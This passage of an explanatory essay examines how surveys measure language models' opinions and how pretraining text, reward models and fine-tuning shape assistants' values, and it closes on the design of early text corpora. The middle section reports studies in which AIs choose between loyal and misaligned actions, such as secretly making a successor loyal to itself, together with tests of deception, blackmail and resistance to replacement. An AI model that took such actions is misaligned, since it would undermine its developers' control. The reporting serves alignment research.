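Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this spread directly using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust and family. Ziaei gave each model descriptions of real respondents, including age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and had it predict each person's answer. The test had 10,000 predictions, covering twelve countries and six questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means that a model's predictions vary as much as people's answers do.

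The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22, so it exaggerated how much people differ. Supervised fine-tuning, the first step in turning it into a model called Tulu 3, cut the ratio to 0.59, and the later steps did not restore the lost variety. The fine-tuned model was barely more accurate than the base model, at 51.2 per cent against 50.3. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time.

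The loss was also greater outside the West. In the base model, the ratio was 1.21 for the five rich Western countries and 1.22 for the other seven, which include Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. The fine-tuned model therefore made people outside the West seem much more alike than they are. Ziaei found similar gaps in most of the other fine-tuned models, but almost no gap in Qwen 3.5 9B.

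These results favour the base model as a source of varied answers. By Wasserstein distance, its predictions were the closest of any model's to the real spread of answers, though some other models were nearly as close. But its errors went in the same direction for both groups of countries, so the absence of a gap does not show that it modelled both equally well. The descriptions also included where each person lived and what they were like, so this was a test of imitation rather than of the model's default answers.

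Whether a narrower spread of answers is a fault depends on what the model is used for. One question asked how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o predicted "never" for every respondent, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. A pollster would count those predictions as errors, but a company building an assistant might be glad of that answer.

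Fine-tuning does not push every model towards the same culture. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. After fine-tuning, Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen became more willing to put the person's preference first, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more inclined to follow the norm. Some base models also seem to favour particular values before fine-tuning. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which gives models situations where two social roles conflict, the base version of Olmo 2 relied on universalism (concern for all people and for nature) in 84 per cent of the cases about society. In cases about family, it relied on benevolence (care for people close to oneself) 37 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the finished assistant.

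Ryan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had little effect on opinions about countries. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used them to rank the world's countries by each model's preferences. They did the same for the reward model that had scored answers during the training of an assistant called Starling. The reward model's ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But Starling's ranking had little in common with the reward model's and stayed close to that of Mistral, its base model. The researchers conclude that a model keeps the preferences it acquired in pretraining on subjects that fine-tuning does not cover.

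## The census questionnaire test: do survey answers reveal a model's opinions?

OpinionQA treats the probabilities a model gives to answer letters as opinions, which makes sense only if those probabilities depend on what the answers mean. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested whether they do, using the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 edition, on subjects such as sex, education, health insurance and income, and put them to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They measured the letter probabilities as OpinionQA does and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

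### A preference for the letter A

One of their measures was normalised entropy, which shows how evenly the probability is spread over the answers. For k options with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, it is

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

The result is 1 if all the options are equally likely and 0 if one option has all the probability. With two options, a 90–10 split scores 0.47.

The entropy of people's answers varies a lot from question to question. Americans' answers split almost evenly when they are asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Each base model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions. Larger models spread their probability more evenly across the answers, whatever the question.

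To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers put the answers to each question in every possible order (or up to 5,000 orders for long lists) while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They defined A-bias as the average probability of the letter A minus 1/k, where k is the number of options and 1/k is the probability A would have if the model had no preference between letters. A model that gives A a probability of 0.8 on a two-option question, whatever A stands for, has an A-bias of 0.3. It appears to describe a population that is 80 per cent male when "male" is listed first and 80 per cent female when "female" is listed first.

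All the models had a substantial bias toward the answer labelled "A", and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Fine-tuning did not reduce it much. The researchers suspected the cause was that English sentences often begin with the word "A", so they relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often. The small models then favoured "I". Their survey answers reflected how English sentences begin in the pretraining data.

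### What is left after shuffling

Averaging a model's answers over all orders of the answer choices cancels any preference for a letter or position. After this adjustment, the base models' answers had an entropy of about 1 on every question, regardless of model size, which made them almost the same as answers chosen at random.

The fine-tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but most were no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The researchers also had models fill in whole questionnaires, one answer at a time. A classifier could tell these from real census forms with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

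Census questions are an odd test of opinions. If a form asks for "this person's sex" without describing the person, an even split is a sensible prediction, though it is a poor one for the question about giving birth. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found very similar results when they tested the open models on the OpinionQA polls and on international surveys of values and attitudes, about 3,800 questions in all.

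An even average doesn't prove that a model has no preference. Suppose a model would choose "agree" over "disagree" with odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, if the letters had no effect, but labelling an option A multiplies its odds by 50. When "agree" is A, its odds are 150 to 1, or 99.3 per cent. When "agree" is B, they are 3 to 50, or 5.7 per cent. The average is 52.5 per cent, so averaging hides most of the preference. The census test therefore shows that this method fails to find opinions in base models, but not that base models have none.

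### How a random answerer comes to represent people

On OpinionQA's scale, a model that answers at random scores higher with some groups than with others. For example, if the model gives each of four ordered options a 25 per cent probability and one group of people splits 30/30/20/20, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 and the score is 0.93.

A second group splits 70/20/5/5, which gives a distance of 1.05 and a score of 0.65. The model seems to represent the first group much better than the second, although it has no view on the question. By contrast, a model that always chose the first option would score 0.57 with the first group and 0.85 with the second.

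Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in real surveys that the closer a group's answers were to an even split, the better nearly every model appeared to represent it. In the OpinionQA polls, people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most even answers, and these were the groups the base models had seemed to match best. People aged 65 and over and widowed people gave the least even answers in their categories, and all the models had matched them poorly. Their uneven answers explain the poor match without any assumption about how much older people write on the web.

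Political questionnaires have a similar problem, which already weakened Rozado's result for base models. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the scoring of the political compass test by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Guessing at random, always choosing the first option and always choosing the same letter all average to the exact centre across different answer orders. Even a single set of random answers usually scores near the centre, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic scale and 1.2 on the social one, both of which run from −10 to 10.

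A base model that scores near the centre may therefore be moderate, or it may not be responding to the questions at all. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) places base models close to zero on its own measure of political bias and their fine-tuned versions further left, but it reports large statistical uncertainty for the base models because their answers were poor.

Answers that don't depend on the question can also look like strong opinions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) showed models 60 of a Swiss politician's answers to a questionnaire and had them predict the politician's answer to another question. They did this for seven questions and nearly 200 politicians. The base version of an early Olmo model predicted "no" all 1,222 times. Taken as opinions, its answers reject both the statement on the free market and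 the one on redistribution. With fewer examples, the model no longer always answered "no".

### Wording, sampling and averages

Two studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on the researcher's choices, even for fine-tuned models. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, changed the presentation of questions in seven ways and measured how often a model gave its most common answer. For questions about opinions and values, the average was 0.89 when they paraphrased the instructions but only 0.33 when they reordered the options.

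For factual questions, the figures were 0.94 and 0.49. The 0.49 is strangely low, since a model that knows the right answer should choose it wherever it appears. Some of the effect of reordering may come from how the researchers matched letters to answers. But layout changes also affected the opinion questions more than the factual ones (0.74 against 0.87), so opinions do seem less stable.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four fine-tuned models. One measure was the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's, with all answers rescaled to a 0–1 scale. Between pairs of countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

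When Libovický randomly sampled survey answers from a Mistral model that reasoned before answering, their distance from the United States' answers was 0.022, about the same as another Western country's. When the program always chose the most probable next word instead, the distance was 0.188, much larger than Iran's.

The good score was misleading too, because the Mistral model gave roughly the right average answers but in combinations that do not resemble those of real people. People's answers to different questions are related. For example, those who want religion to have a bigger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions and compared the resulting patterns. Any two countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, but the Mistral model was 1.62 from the United States.

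### What defenders of surveys can say

Santurkar and colleagues checked the effect of answer order by rerunning OpinionQA with each question's options in one random order, the same for all models. Most scores fell somewhat, but the ranking of the models and the groups each one matched stayed largely the same.

This is a weak defence of the base models' results, because a model that answers at random would also match the same groups after a shuffle. It is a better defence of the finding on text-davinci-003, the fine-tuned model closest to liberals. After the shuffle, that model scored 0.703 with very liberal people and 0.639 with very conservative ones, a slightly wider gap than before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such shifts could be artefacts of answer order. But random answering would push the result in the opposite direction, because all four base models, whose answers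 were probably closer to random, matched very conservative people slightly better than very liberal ones.

Larger and newer fine-tuned models also respond more to the content of the options. In the census test, fine-tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put bills, court cases and poll questions to 43 models. They found that shuffling the options made little difference, except to a model with 1 billion parameters.

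A model's answers can differ from people's even when they don't depend on the order of the options. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol play members of the public and answer questions from real surveys. The simulated results differed from the population's by an average of 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 points with the order shuffled. On housing policy, 98.8 per cent of the simulated people put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 per cent of real respondents.

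Another defence is to ask each question many times in different words, as Ceron and colleagues did when they compared models with their training data. Repetition shows how much the wording matters and averages out some of its effects. In an example from Haller and colleagues, a small fine-tuned Llama model with no examples to follow answered "no" to the statement that innocent individuals "have no need to fear state security measures", but "yes" to a paraphrase about a person who has not committed any crime.

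But averaging can't remove a habit that affects every wording. In Haller and colleagues' main test, the model with the most stable results across 50 paraphrases of each question was the Olmo model that always answered "no".

### Other ways to examine a base model

Researchers can avoid answer letters by having a base model continue a text, which is what it was trained to do. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues tried this alongside other methods on eleven base and fine-tuned models in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). They gave each model the beginning of a Wikipedia text about a person or group and used software to score what it wrote next. Continuations of texts about African Americans were more often toxic than those about European Americans, and continuations about Islam were more often toxic than those about Christianity. The pattern was weaker in fine-tuned models.

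Free continuation can show that a model treats two groups differently in a particular kind of text, but not that it has a general attitude toward them. The result also depends on the scoring software. The models treated African Americans worse than European Americans by a measure of toxicity, but better by a measure of sentiment.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found that the same finished assistant appeared to have different political leanings depending on how requests were written. It compared two kinds of requests about subjects such as immigration and climate change: those made by inserting the subject into a fixed template, and more natural ones written by a language model. The difference was most visible when the request was meant to be neutral.

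Weeber and colleagues also used short descriptions of imaginary people, a method that sociologists use to uncover prejudice. In one task, people and models answered as a landlord and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to invite an applicant to view a property. German respondents rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men, all else being equal. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower and the fine-tuned version 0.05 points higher. A large base model can therefore give survey answers that depend on content, and in this case they resembled people's prejudices. The base version of the 8-billion-parameter model showed almost no effect of any characteristic, including the applicants' jobs, so its ratings don't show that it is unprejudiced. Many of the base models' replies were unusable, often because they listed several answers.

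Another method is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to complete statements. A researcher takes two replies to the same question that express opposite views and multiplies the probabilities of the words in each. This works for base models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions. But the product also depends on length and vocabulary. If every word has a probability of 0.1, two extra words make a reply 100 times less probable, whichever view it expresses. The statements therefore need to match closely in everything except the opinion, and even then stock phrases can distort the comparison, as they can with party manifestos.

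Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' answers to questionnaires about values and personality with the probabilities the models gave to replies. They took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits, and calculated how probable eight open models found each reply. For values, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the questionnaire rankings, while two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 with each other. Adjusting for the length of the replies did not remove the gap. The questionnaires often make it obvious which value they are measuring, and when the researchers disguised this, the models' answers became less consistent. The comparison shows that agreement between questionnaires is poor evidence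 of how a model will reply to a request, though it does not show which ranking is right.

Without the worked examples used in Haller and colleagues' test, base models rarely gave "yes" or "no" a high enough probability to measure. The examples also let researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version on the same task. For the statement that a parent should stay at home with a child, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated politicians' agreement by 21 percentage points, and the fine-tuned version underestimated it by 26.5.

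This measures how well a model predicts a known group's answers and in which direction it errs, but it is weak evidence of what the model would write without the examples. The results were about as stable when random answers replaced the politicians' answers, so much of the gain in stability comes from showing the model the format. But the random answers also changed the measured biases and reversed some of them.

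### Whose opinion is it?

All these methods give a base model some text to continue, and the answer depends on that text. Even without an introduction, a multiple-choice question resembles part of an exam or a quiz, and the model predicts the letter that would follow in such a document. Aldahoul and colleagues, who had models answer as voters, judges or members of Congress, conclude that a model has a "family of conditional response distributions" and no single underlying ideology. Santurkar and colleagues also do not regard models as having their own opinions.

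Researchers can test an assistant in the setting where most people use it, but a base model has no comparable default. In the earlier example about taxes, the base model gave "necessary" a probability of 0.95 after the opening of a trade-union newsletter and 0.1 after the opening of a libertarian blog. Averaging these results requires a weight for each context, which the questionnaire cannot supply. The average is 0.525 if the two contexts count equally and 0.78 if the newsletter counts for 80 per cent.

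The least arbitrary choice is to weight each context by its share of the pretraining data. The average is then close to the share of the data that calls taxes necessary, because pretraining teaches the model to match that share. Defined this way, the base model has an opinion, but that opinion is a fact about the corpus, so it cannot serve as independent evidence that the corpus is neutral. Researchers could estimate it by counting documents, and it changes whenever the developer changes a filter.

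## Training on text about AI: does the base model leave a mark on the assistant?

A skew in the base model would matter little if fine-tuning replaced it. Testing whether it does requires models that differ in one known way in pretraining and get identical fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained such models for Geodesic Research, an AI safety group in Cambridge, varying the pretraining text about AI. They suspected that a model told to answer as an AI would behave like the AIs in its training text, which includes science fiction and many warnings about dangerous machines.

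### Four models with different text about AI

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got the data unchanged. For another, the team used a keyword list to remove nearly everything about AI, then filled the gap by repeating other documents. The team deliberately made the list too broad, and it matched 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. For example, it matched any document that contained both "robot" and "dangerous".

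The other two models were trained on the unchanged data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, lectures and film plots. The AIs in one model's documents behave badly, while those in the other's behave well, often after considering and rejecting the bad option.

The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned. They built the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each version. They held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

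All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, first with two passes over 2.15 million conversations and then with about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | Fine-tuned, told "You are an AI assistant" | Fine-tuned, told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
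| Unchanged | 44.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 12.4 | 13.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the model trained with text about well-behaved AI was 35.5 points below the one trained on unchanged data. After fine-tuning, the gap was 28.6 points when both models were told they were AI assistants, which is close to what the base models had been told, and 21.7 points without that instruction. Fine-tuning therefore removed between a fifth and two fifths of the gap. Removing text about AI had a smaller effect before fine-tuning, 13.8 points, which shrank to 9.6 or 4.1 points depending on the instruction.

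Results on the textbook questions were similar. The documents about well-behaved AI cut the base model's rate from 39.6 to 5.9 per cent, and a gap of 20 to 29 points remained after fine-tuning, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The result for the unchanged data is harder to interpret. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50 per cent. The unchanged base model scored close to that, at 44.7 per cent, and had the strongest preference for one position. Its score may partly come from choosing by position, which makes the comparison with the filtered model less convincing. A score of 9.2 per cent is much too low to explain this way.

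Adding text about misbehaving AI raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the questions that matched the added text, and hardly at all on the textbook questions. After fine-tuning, however, that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unchanged data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for fine-tuning to target. This reversal makes an assistant's behaviour harder to predict from its corpus than if the skew had simply persisted.

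Fine-tuning removed most of some effects, including a difference in scores on a personality questionnaire. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on data that included text about well-behaved AI scored lower for Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the model trained on unchanged data.

It is also uncertain how stable the surviving effects are. When Tice and colleagues trained the finished assistants further on multiple-choice questions and Python code, the assistants' rates stayed about the same. But the first version of the study, from December 2025, used much less synthetic text, and similar extra training then returned two of the models to roughly their base rates. In that version, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI also stayed worse than the unchanged one after fine-tuning, at 60 against 46 per cent. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, so nobody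 knows how much the results would vary by chance.

### Early or late in pretraining

The team also tried adding the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. Each of these models was trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount used for the main models. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after fine-tuning. The tests after fine-tuning left out the instruction about being an AI assistant.

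| When the team added the documents | Well-behaved AI | Misbehaving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 → 13.2 | 50.8 → 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 → 24.2 | 67.2 → 44.6 |
| At the very end | 0.9 → 15.2 | 73.5 → 45.7 |

Documents added late in training changed the base model more, but fine-tuning also undid more of that change. Adding documents about well-behaved AI only at the very end still worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with far less text. Documents about misbehaving AI made the assistant worse than the unchanged model (34.9 per cent) only when they were added late. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for these patterns.

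Minder (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a clearer advantage for starting early. Minder trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on text designed to give the assistant a particular identity and set of values. Adding this text only at the end of pretraining did not shift the models' value priorities, and those models made worse choices in moral dilemmas than models trained on it from the start. The advantage of starting early grew with the amount of pretraining. The two studies used different text and different tests, so timing may matter more for some values than for others.

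### Beyond questions that resemble the training text

A reader of the first version suspected that much of the effect arose because the test questions closely resembled the synthetic documents. The textbook questions only partly address this concern, because they are also short dilemmas about AI. Stories had a much smaller effect than the scenario-based documents. One set of stories consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn.

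OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harder test. OpenAI took a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about misbehaving AI. A third copy got neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

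On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In chat tests, which included deception and blackmail, the copies trained on good and bad AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly overall. OpenAI's researchers suspect that both kinds of document made good and bad behaviour more salient to the model, regardless of which the AI in the story chose. They used only 340 million tokens of this text and added it after pretraining, so using more text or adding it earlier might have had a more lasting effect.

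### What reward models inherit from Llama and Gemma

People can judge only a limited number of answers, so developers use those judgements to train a reward model, which scores the assistant's answers during fine-tuning. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, so it could inherit a leaning from pretraining that it is meant to correct.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the scores for words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with the scores for words associated with communion, such as "love" and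 "friends".

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing. The difference was moderate. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

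The ten models were trained on different preference data, which might have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues looked at small Llama and Gemma models that had not been turned into reward models, and found the same pattern in the probabilities the models gave to words, even in the versions with no fine-tuning. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings, so any remaining difference had to come from the starting models.

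With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely close it, and that many did not close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method preserves more of the original model.

The experiment started from versions of Llama and Gemma that their developers had already fine-tuned, so the argument that the difference came from pretraining depends on the word probabilities. The two model families differ in design as well as data, so the study cannot show which text, if any, caused the difference.

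A formula in the paper shows how a starting model's preferences can survive. Training with a reward model aims at

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β · reward)

where β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose a model is four times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reward doubles the relative odds of "love". The model will still favour "freedom" by 2 to 1. If the reward model has inherited some of the same preference, it might raise the odds of "love" by only a quarter, which leaves "freedom" ahead by 3.2 to 1. The starting model then affects the result twice.

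### Does *Value Drifts* contradict this?

Bhatia and colleagues found that the first stage of fine-tuning largely sets the positions a model expresses, which seems to be evidence against a lasting mark from the base model. They estimated that 72 per cent of the relevant conversations in WildChat, a fine-tuning dataset, were neutral, while 67 per cent of the relevant examples in Alpaca, another, supported the policy or idea in question. The models moved towards the positions in whichever dataset they were trained on.

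Ordinary preference data then changed little, and even with pairs that took opposite positions, the effect depended on the training method. On immigration, training a small Llama model directly on pairs that favoured support raised its support by 53 percentage points. Using the same pairs to train a reward model first left the Llama model's support unchanged. The formula helps explain this, because the "old probability" at that stage comes from the model after supervised fine-tuning.

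Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports something similar for much larger models. Researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. This suggests that later training stages contribute little to that behavior, but it doesn't show how much comes from pretraining and how much from SFT.

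The main studies changed different things:

| Study | What differed | What the researchers measured | Parameters | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI in pretraining | Choices in dilemmas about AI | 6.9 billion | 2.15 million conversations, twice, then about 260,000 pairs |
| Christian and colleagues (own models) | Starting model | Scores for single words | 2 to 3 billion | 13,000 to 106,000 pairs |
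| Bhatia and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and method | Positions on 11 topics | 3 to 8 billion | 47,000 or 256,000 examples, three times, then usually about 61,000 pairs |

Bhatia and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, so their results are compatible with those of the other two papers. The amount of fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference in results, since Tice and colleagues used several times as much and still found an effect of pretraining.

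I think the subject of the fine-tuning data explains more.

WildChat contains many conversations about politics, and the models learned to answer political questions the way those conversations do. Tice and colleagues' safety examples were mostly about harmful requests from users, not AIs that deceive their developers. Preference data rarely includes a choice between love and freedom. Ryan and colleagues found that Starling kept its base model's preferences among countries, which also fits this explanation. OpenAI's result fits less well, because the effect faded even though the later training had no safety examples.

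Earlier training can also change how a model generalises from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that gave different reasons for liking certain cheeses. In one set the reason was that they are affordable, and in the other that they are American. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed those cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper art and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics, a difference that tests on cheese alone could have missed.

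### Correcting a skewed corpus later

A developer who knows what the skew is can probably correct it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* found that example conversations could reliably give Gemini 3 Flash chosen traits, even in situations unlike the examples. The correction should probably be in the language where the skew appears, since the effect of scripted Chinese news shrank when the fine-tuning examples were in Chinese.

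More fine-tuning helps, up to a point. Li and colleagues also trained models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. At every amount, these models misbehaved less than models that hadn't seen the documents. For one model, the advantage nearly vanished at 80,000 examples when the examples included written reasoning.

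A skew that nobody has noticed is much harder to correct. A developer would have little reason to check whether a reward model prefers "freedom" to "love", and general-purpose preference data may leave such a difference in place. Fine-tuning data can also add its own skew, as Alpaca did. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing the offending examples often works surprisingly poorly.

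Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI also does not protect a model from bad fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues trained their four assistants on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including the one whose pretraining had featured such text.

Developers can also add corrective text before fine-tuning without repeating all of pretraining, which cost Geodesic Research about $35,000 per model even at its small scale. Geodesic has since moved away from full pretraining runs because it found that midtraining can be enough. This lets it work with larger models that other organisations have already pretrained.

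## The Brown Corpus and the British National Corpus: designing a balanced sample

The linguists who built the first computer corpora could include only a limited amount of text, because somebody had to punch every line onto a card before a machine could read it. They therefore had to ask what a collection must contain to represent a language. Developers of language models usually collect whatever text they can get and then decide what to remove, but anyone who calls pretraining data representative needs an answer to the same question.

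### The Brown Corpus

Nelson Francis and Henry Kucera of Brown University released the Brown Corpus in 1964. It has just over a million words of edited American prose from 1961, in 500 samples of about 2,000 words each. Their *Manual of Information* (Francis and Kucera, 1964) explains how they chose the samples.

In February 1963 six scholars, including Francis and Kucera, met at Brown and drew up a list of categories. Each separately proposed how many samples every category should get, and the averages became the first draft of the design. Francis and Kucera later changed a few numbers and subdivided the categories according to how much of each kind of text had been published in 1961.

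| Kind of prose | Samples |
|---|---|
| Fiction and humour | 126 |
| Newspaper reports, editorials and reviews | 88 |
| Learned writing | 80 |
| Essays, biography and memoirs | 75 |
| Popular lore | 48 |
| Skills and hobbies | 36 |
| Government documents and other institutional prose | 30 |
| Religion | 17 |

Francis and Kucera made most of the remaining choices at random. They used random numbers to pick each publication from a list, and then the page on which the sample would begin. For most categories, the list was the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. For daily newspapers, it was the papers that the New York Public Library kept on microfilm, plus the Providence Journal. Some of the magazines came from a large second-hand shop in New York. Random selection kept the designers' tastes out of the choice of individual texts, but they could only draw from what the libraries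 and the shop had kept.

The Brown Corpus's compilers left out verse, plays and any fiction that was more than half dialogue. Otherwise they chose texts for being typical, not for "any subjectively determined excellence", which is nearly the opposite of what a quality filter does.

The corpus is balanced by kind of writing, but none of its categories concerns opinions, so the balance of views is left to chance. For example, it has ten samples of editorials stating a newspaper's own position. If American newspapers had split evenly on some question and all ten editorials had discussed it, a random draw would still have produced a split of 7 to 3 or worse about a third of the time.

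Other linguists copied the design. ICAME's *Manual of Information* for the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus describes a British counterpart with the same year, size and sampling principles. Copying makes sense even if the original proportions were somewhat arbitrary. If both corpora contain too many westerns, much of the effect cancels out when they are used to compare American and British English.

### The British National Corpus

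The British National Corpus (BNC) is about a hundred times as large as the Brown Corpus. A consortium from industry and universities built it between 1991 and 1994, according to *British National Corpus (BNC)*, a page by the Helsinki research group VARIENG. Its planned uses included dictionaries, language teaching and artificial intelligence.

The *BNC User Reference Guide* explains most of the British National Corpus's proportions. The designers first distinguished the language people produce from the language they receive. Published text is a poor sample of what people write, because few people write for publication, but a much better sample of what they read. It is also easier to get. The designers wanted to account for both production and reception, and in practice took most of the written part from published text.

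| Part of the corpus | Target (%) | Share of words collected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, out of the whole corpus | 10 | 10.6 |
| Books, out of all writing | 60 | 57.2 |
| Periodicals, out of all writing | 30 | 32.5 |
| Other writing, such as leaflets, letters and scripts | 10 | 10.3 |
| Fiction and other imaginative work, out of all writing | 25 | 18.8 |

The reasons for these targets differ a lot. The designers thought an ideal corpus would contain a high proportion of speech, but they could afford only 10 per cent because recording and transcribing speech costs far more than obtaining written text. For imaginative writing, publishers' catalogues suggested a share well below 25 per cent. The designers set a higher target because of the "influential cultural role" of literature, but did not meet it. They agreed the shares of subjects such as science and commerce among themselves, loosely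 following twenty years of British book publishing.

A few titles sell in huge numbers, so a corpus in proportion to sales would have contained very little variety, although sales figures might seem a more objective guide to what people read. The team instead drew about half of the books at random from a catalogue of books in print and filled the remaining quotas from bestseller lists, literary prizes, library loans and the books most in demand at university libraries. It took at most 120,000 words from any bestselling author, much as Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from a domain. It also needed permission from copyright owners, and when they refused or never replied, it had to drop or replace the text.

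There is no catalogue of conversations to sample from, so for this part the team sampled people. It recruited 124 adults across the United Kingdom, aiming for equal numbers of men and women, of six age groups and of four social classes, and had them record their conversations for up to a week. Equal numbers don't reflect the population's proportions unless the groups are the same size. The amount of recorded speech was also uneven, with people from the highest class band accounting for 32 per cent of the words in the finished conversational part and those from the lowest for 15 per cent.

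A sample of ordinary speakers would also have missed most lectures, sermons and broadcast interviews, which have few speakers and many listeners. The team collected these separately, aiming for four equal parts: education, business, public institutions and leisure. So the spoken tenth of the BNC combines a sample of speakers with a sample of kinds of speech.

### Proportion or coverage

While the BNC was under construction, the linguist Douglas Biber's *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993) discussed how to define a corpus's target population and whether to sample it proportionally or by strata. The definition has to come first, and "English" is too vague. "Prose printed in the United States in 1961" is specific enough for someone to check whether a text belongs.

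Proportional sampling gives each kind of text the share it has in that population. In stratified sampling, the designer divides the population into kinds of text and samples each one, so that rare kinds get enough text to study. Suppose that 95 per cent of the words people produce are conversation and 0.1 per cent are court judgments. A proportional corpus of a million words would contain 950,000 words of conversation and 1,000 words of judgments, half the length of one Brown sample. A linguist would learn almost nothing from it about how judges write. A stratified corpus of the same size could give 50,000 words to each of twenty kinds of text, including judgments.

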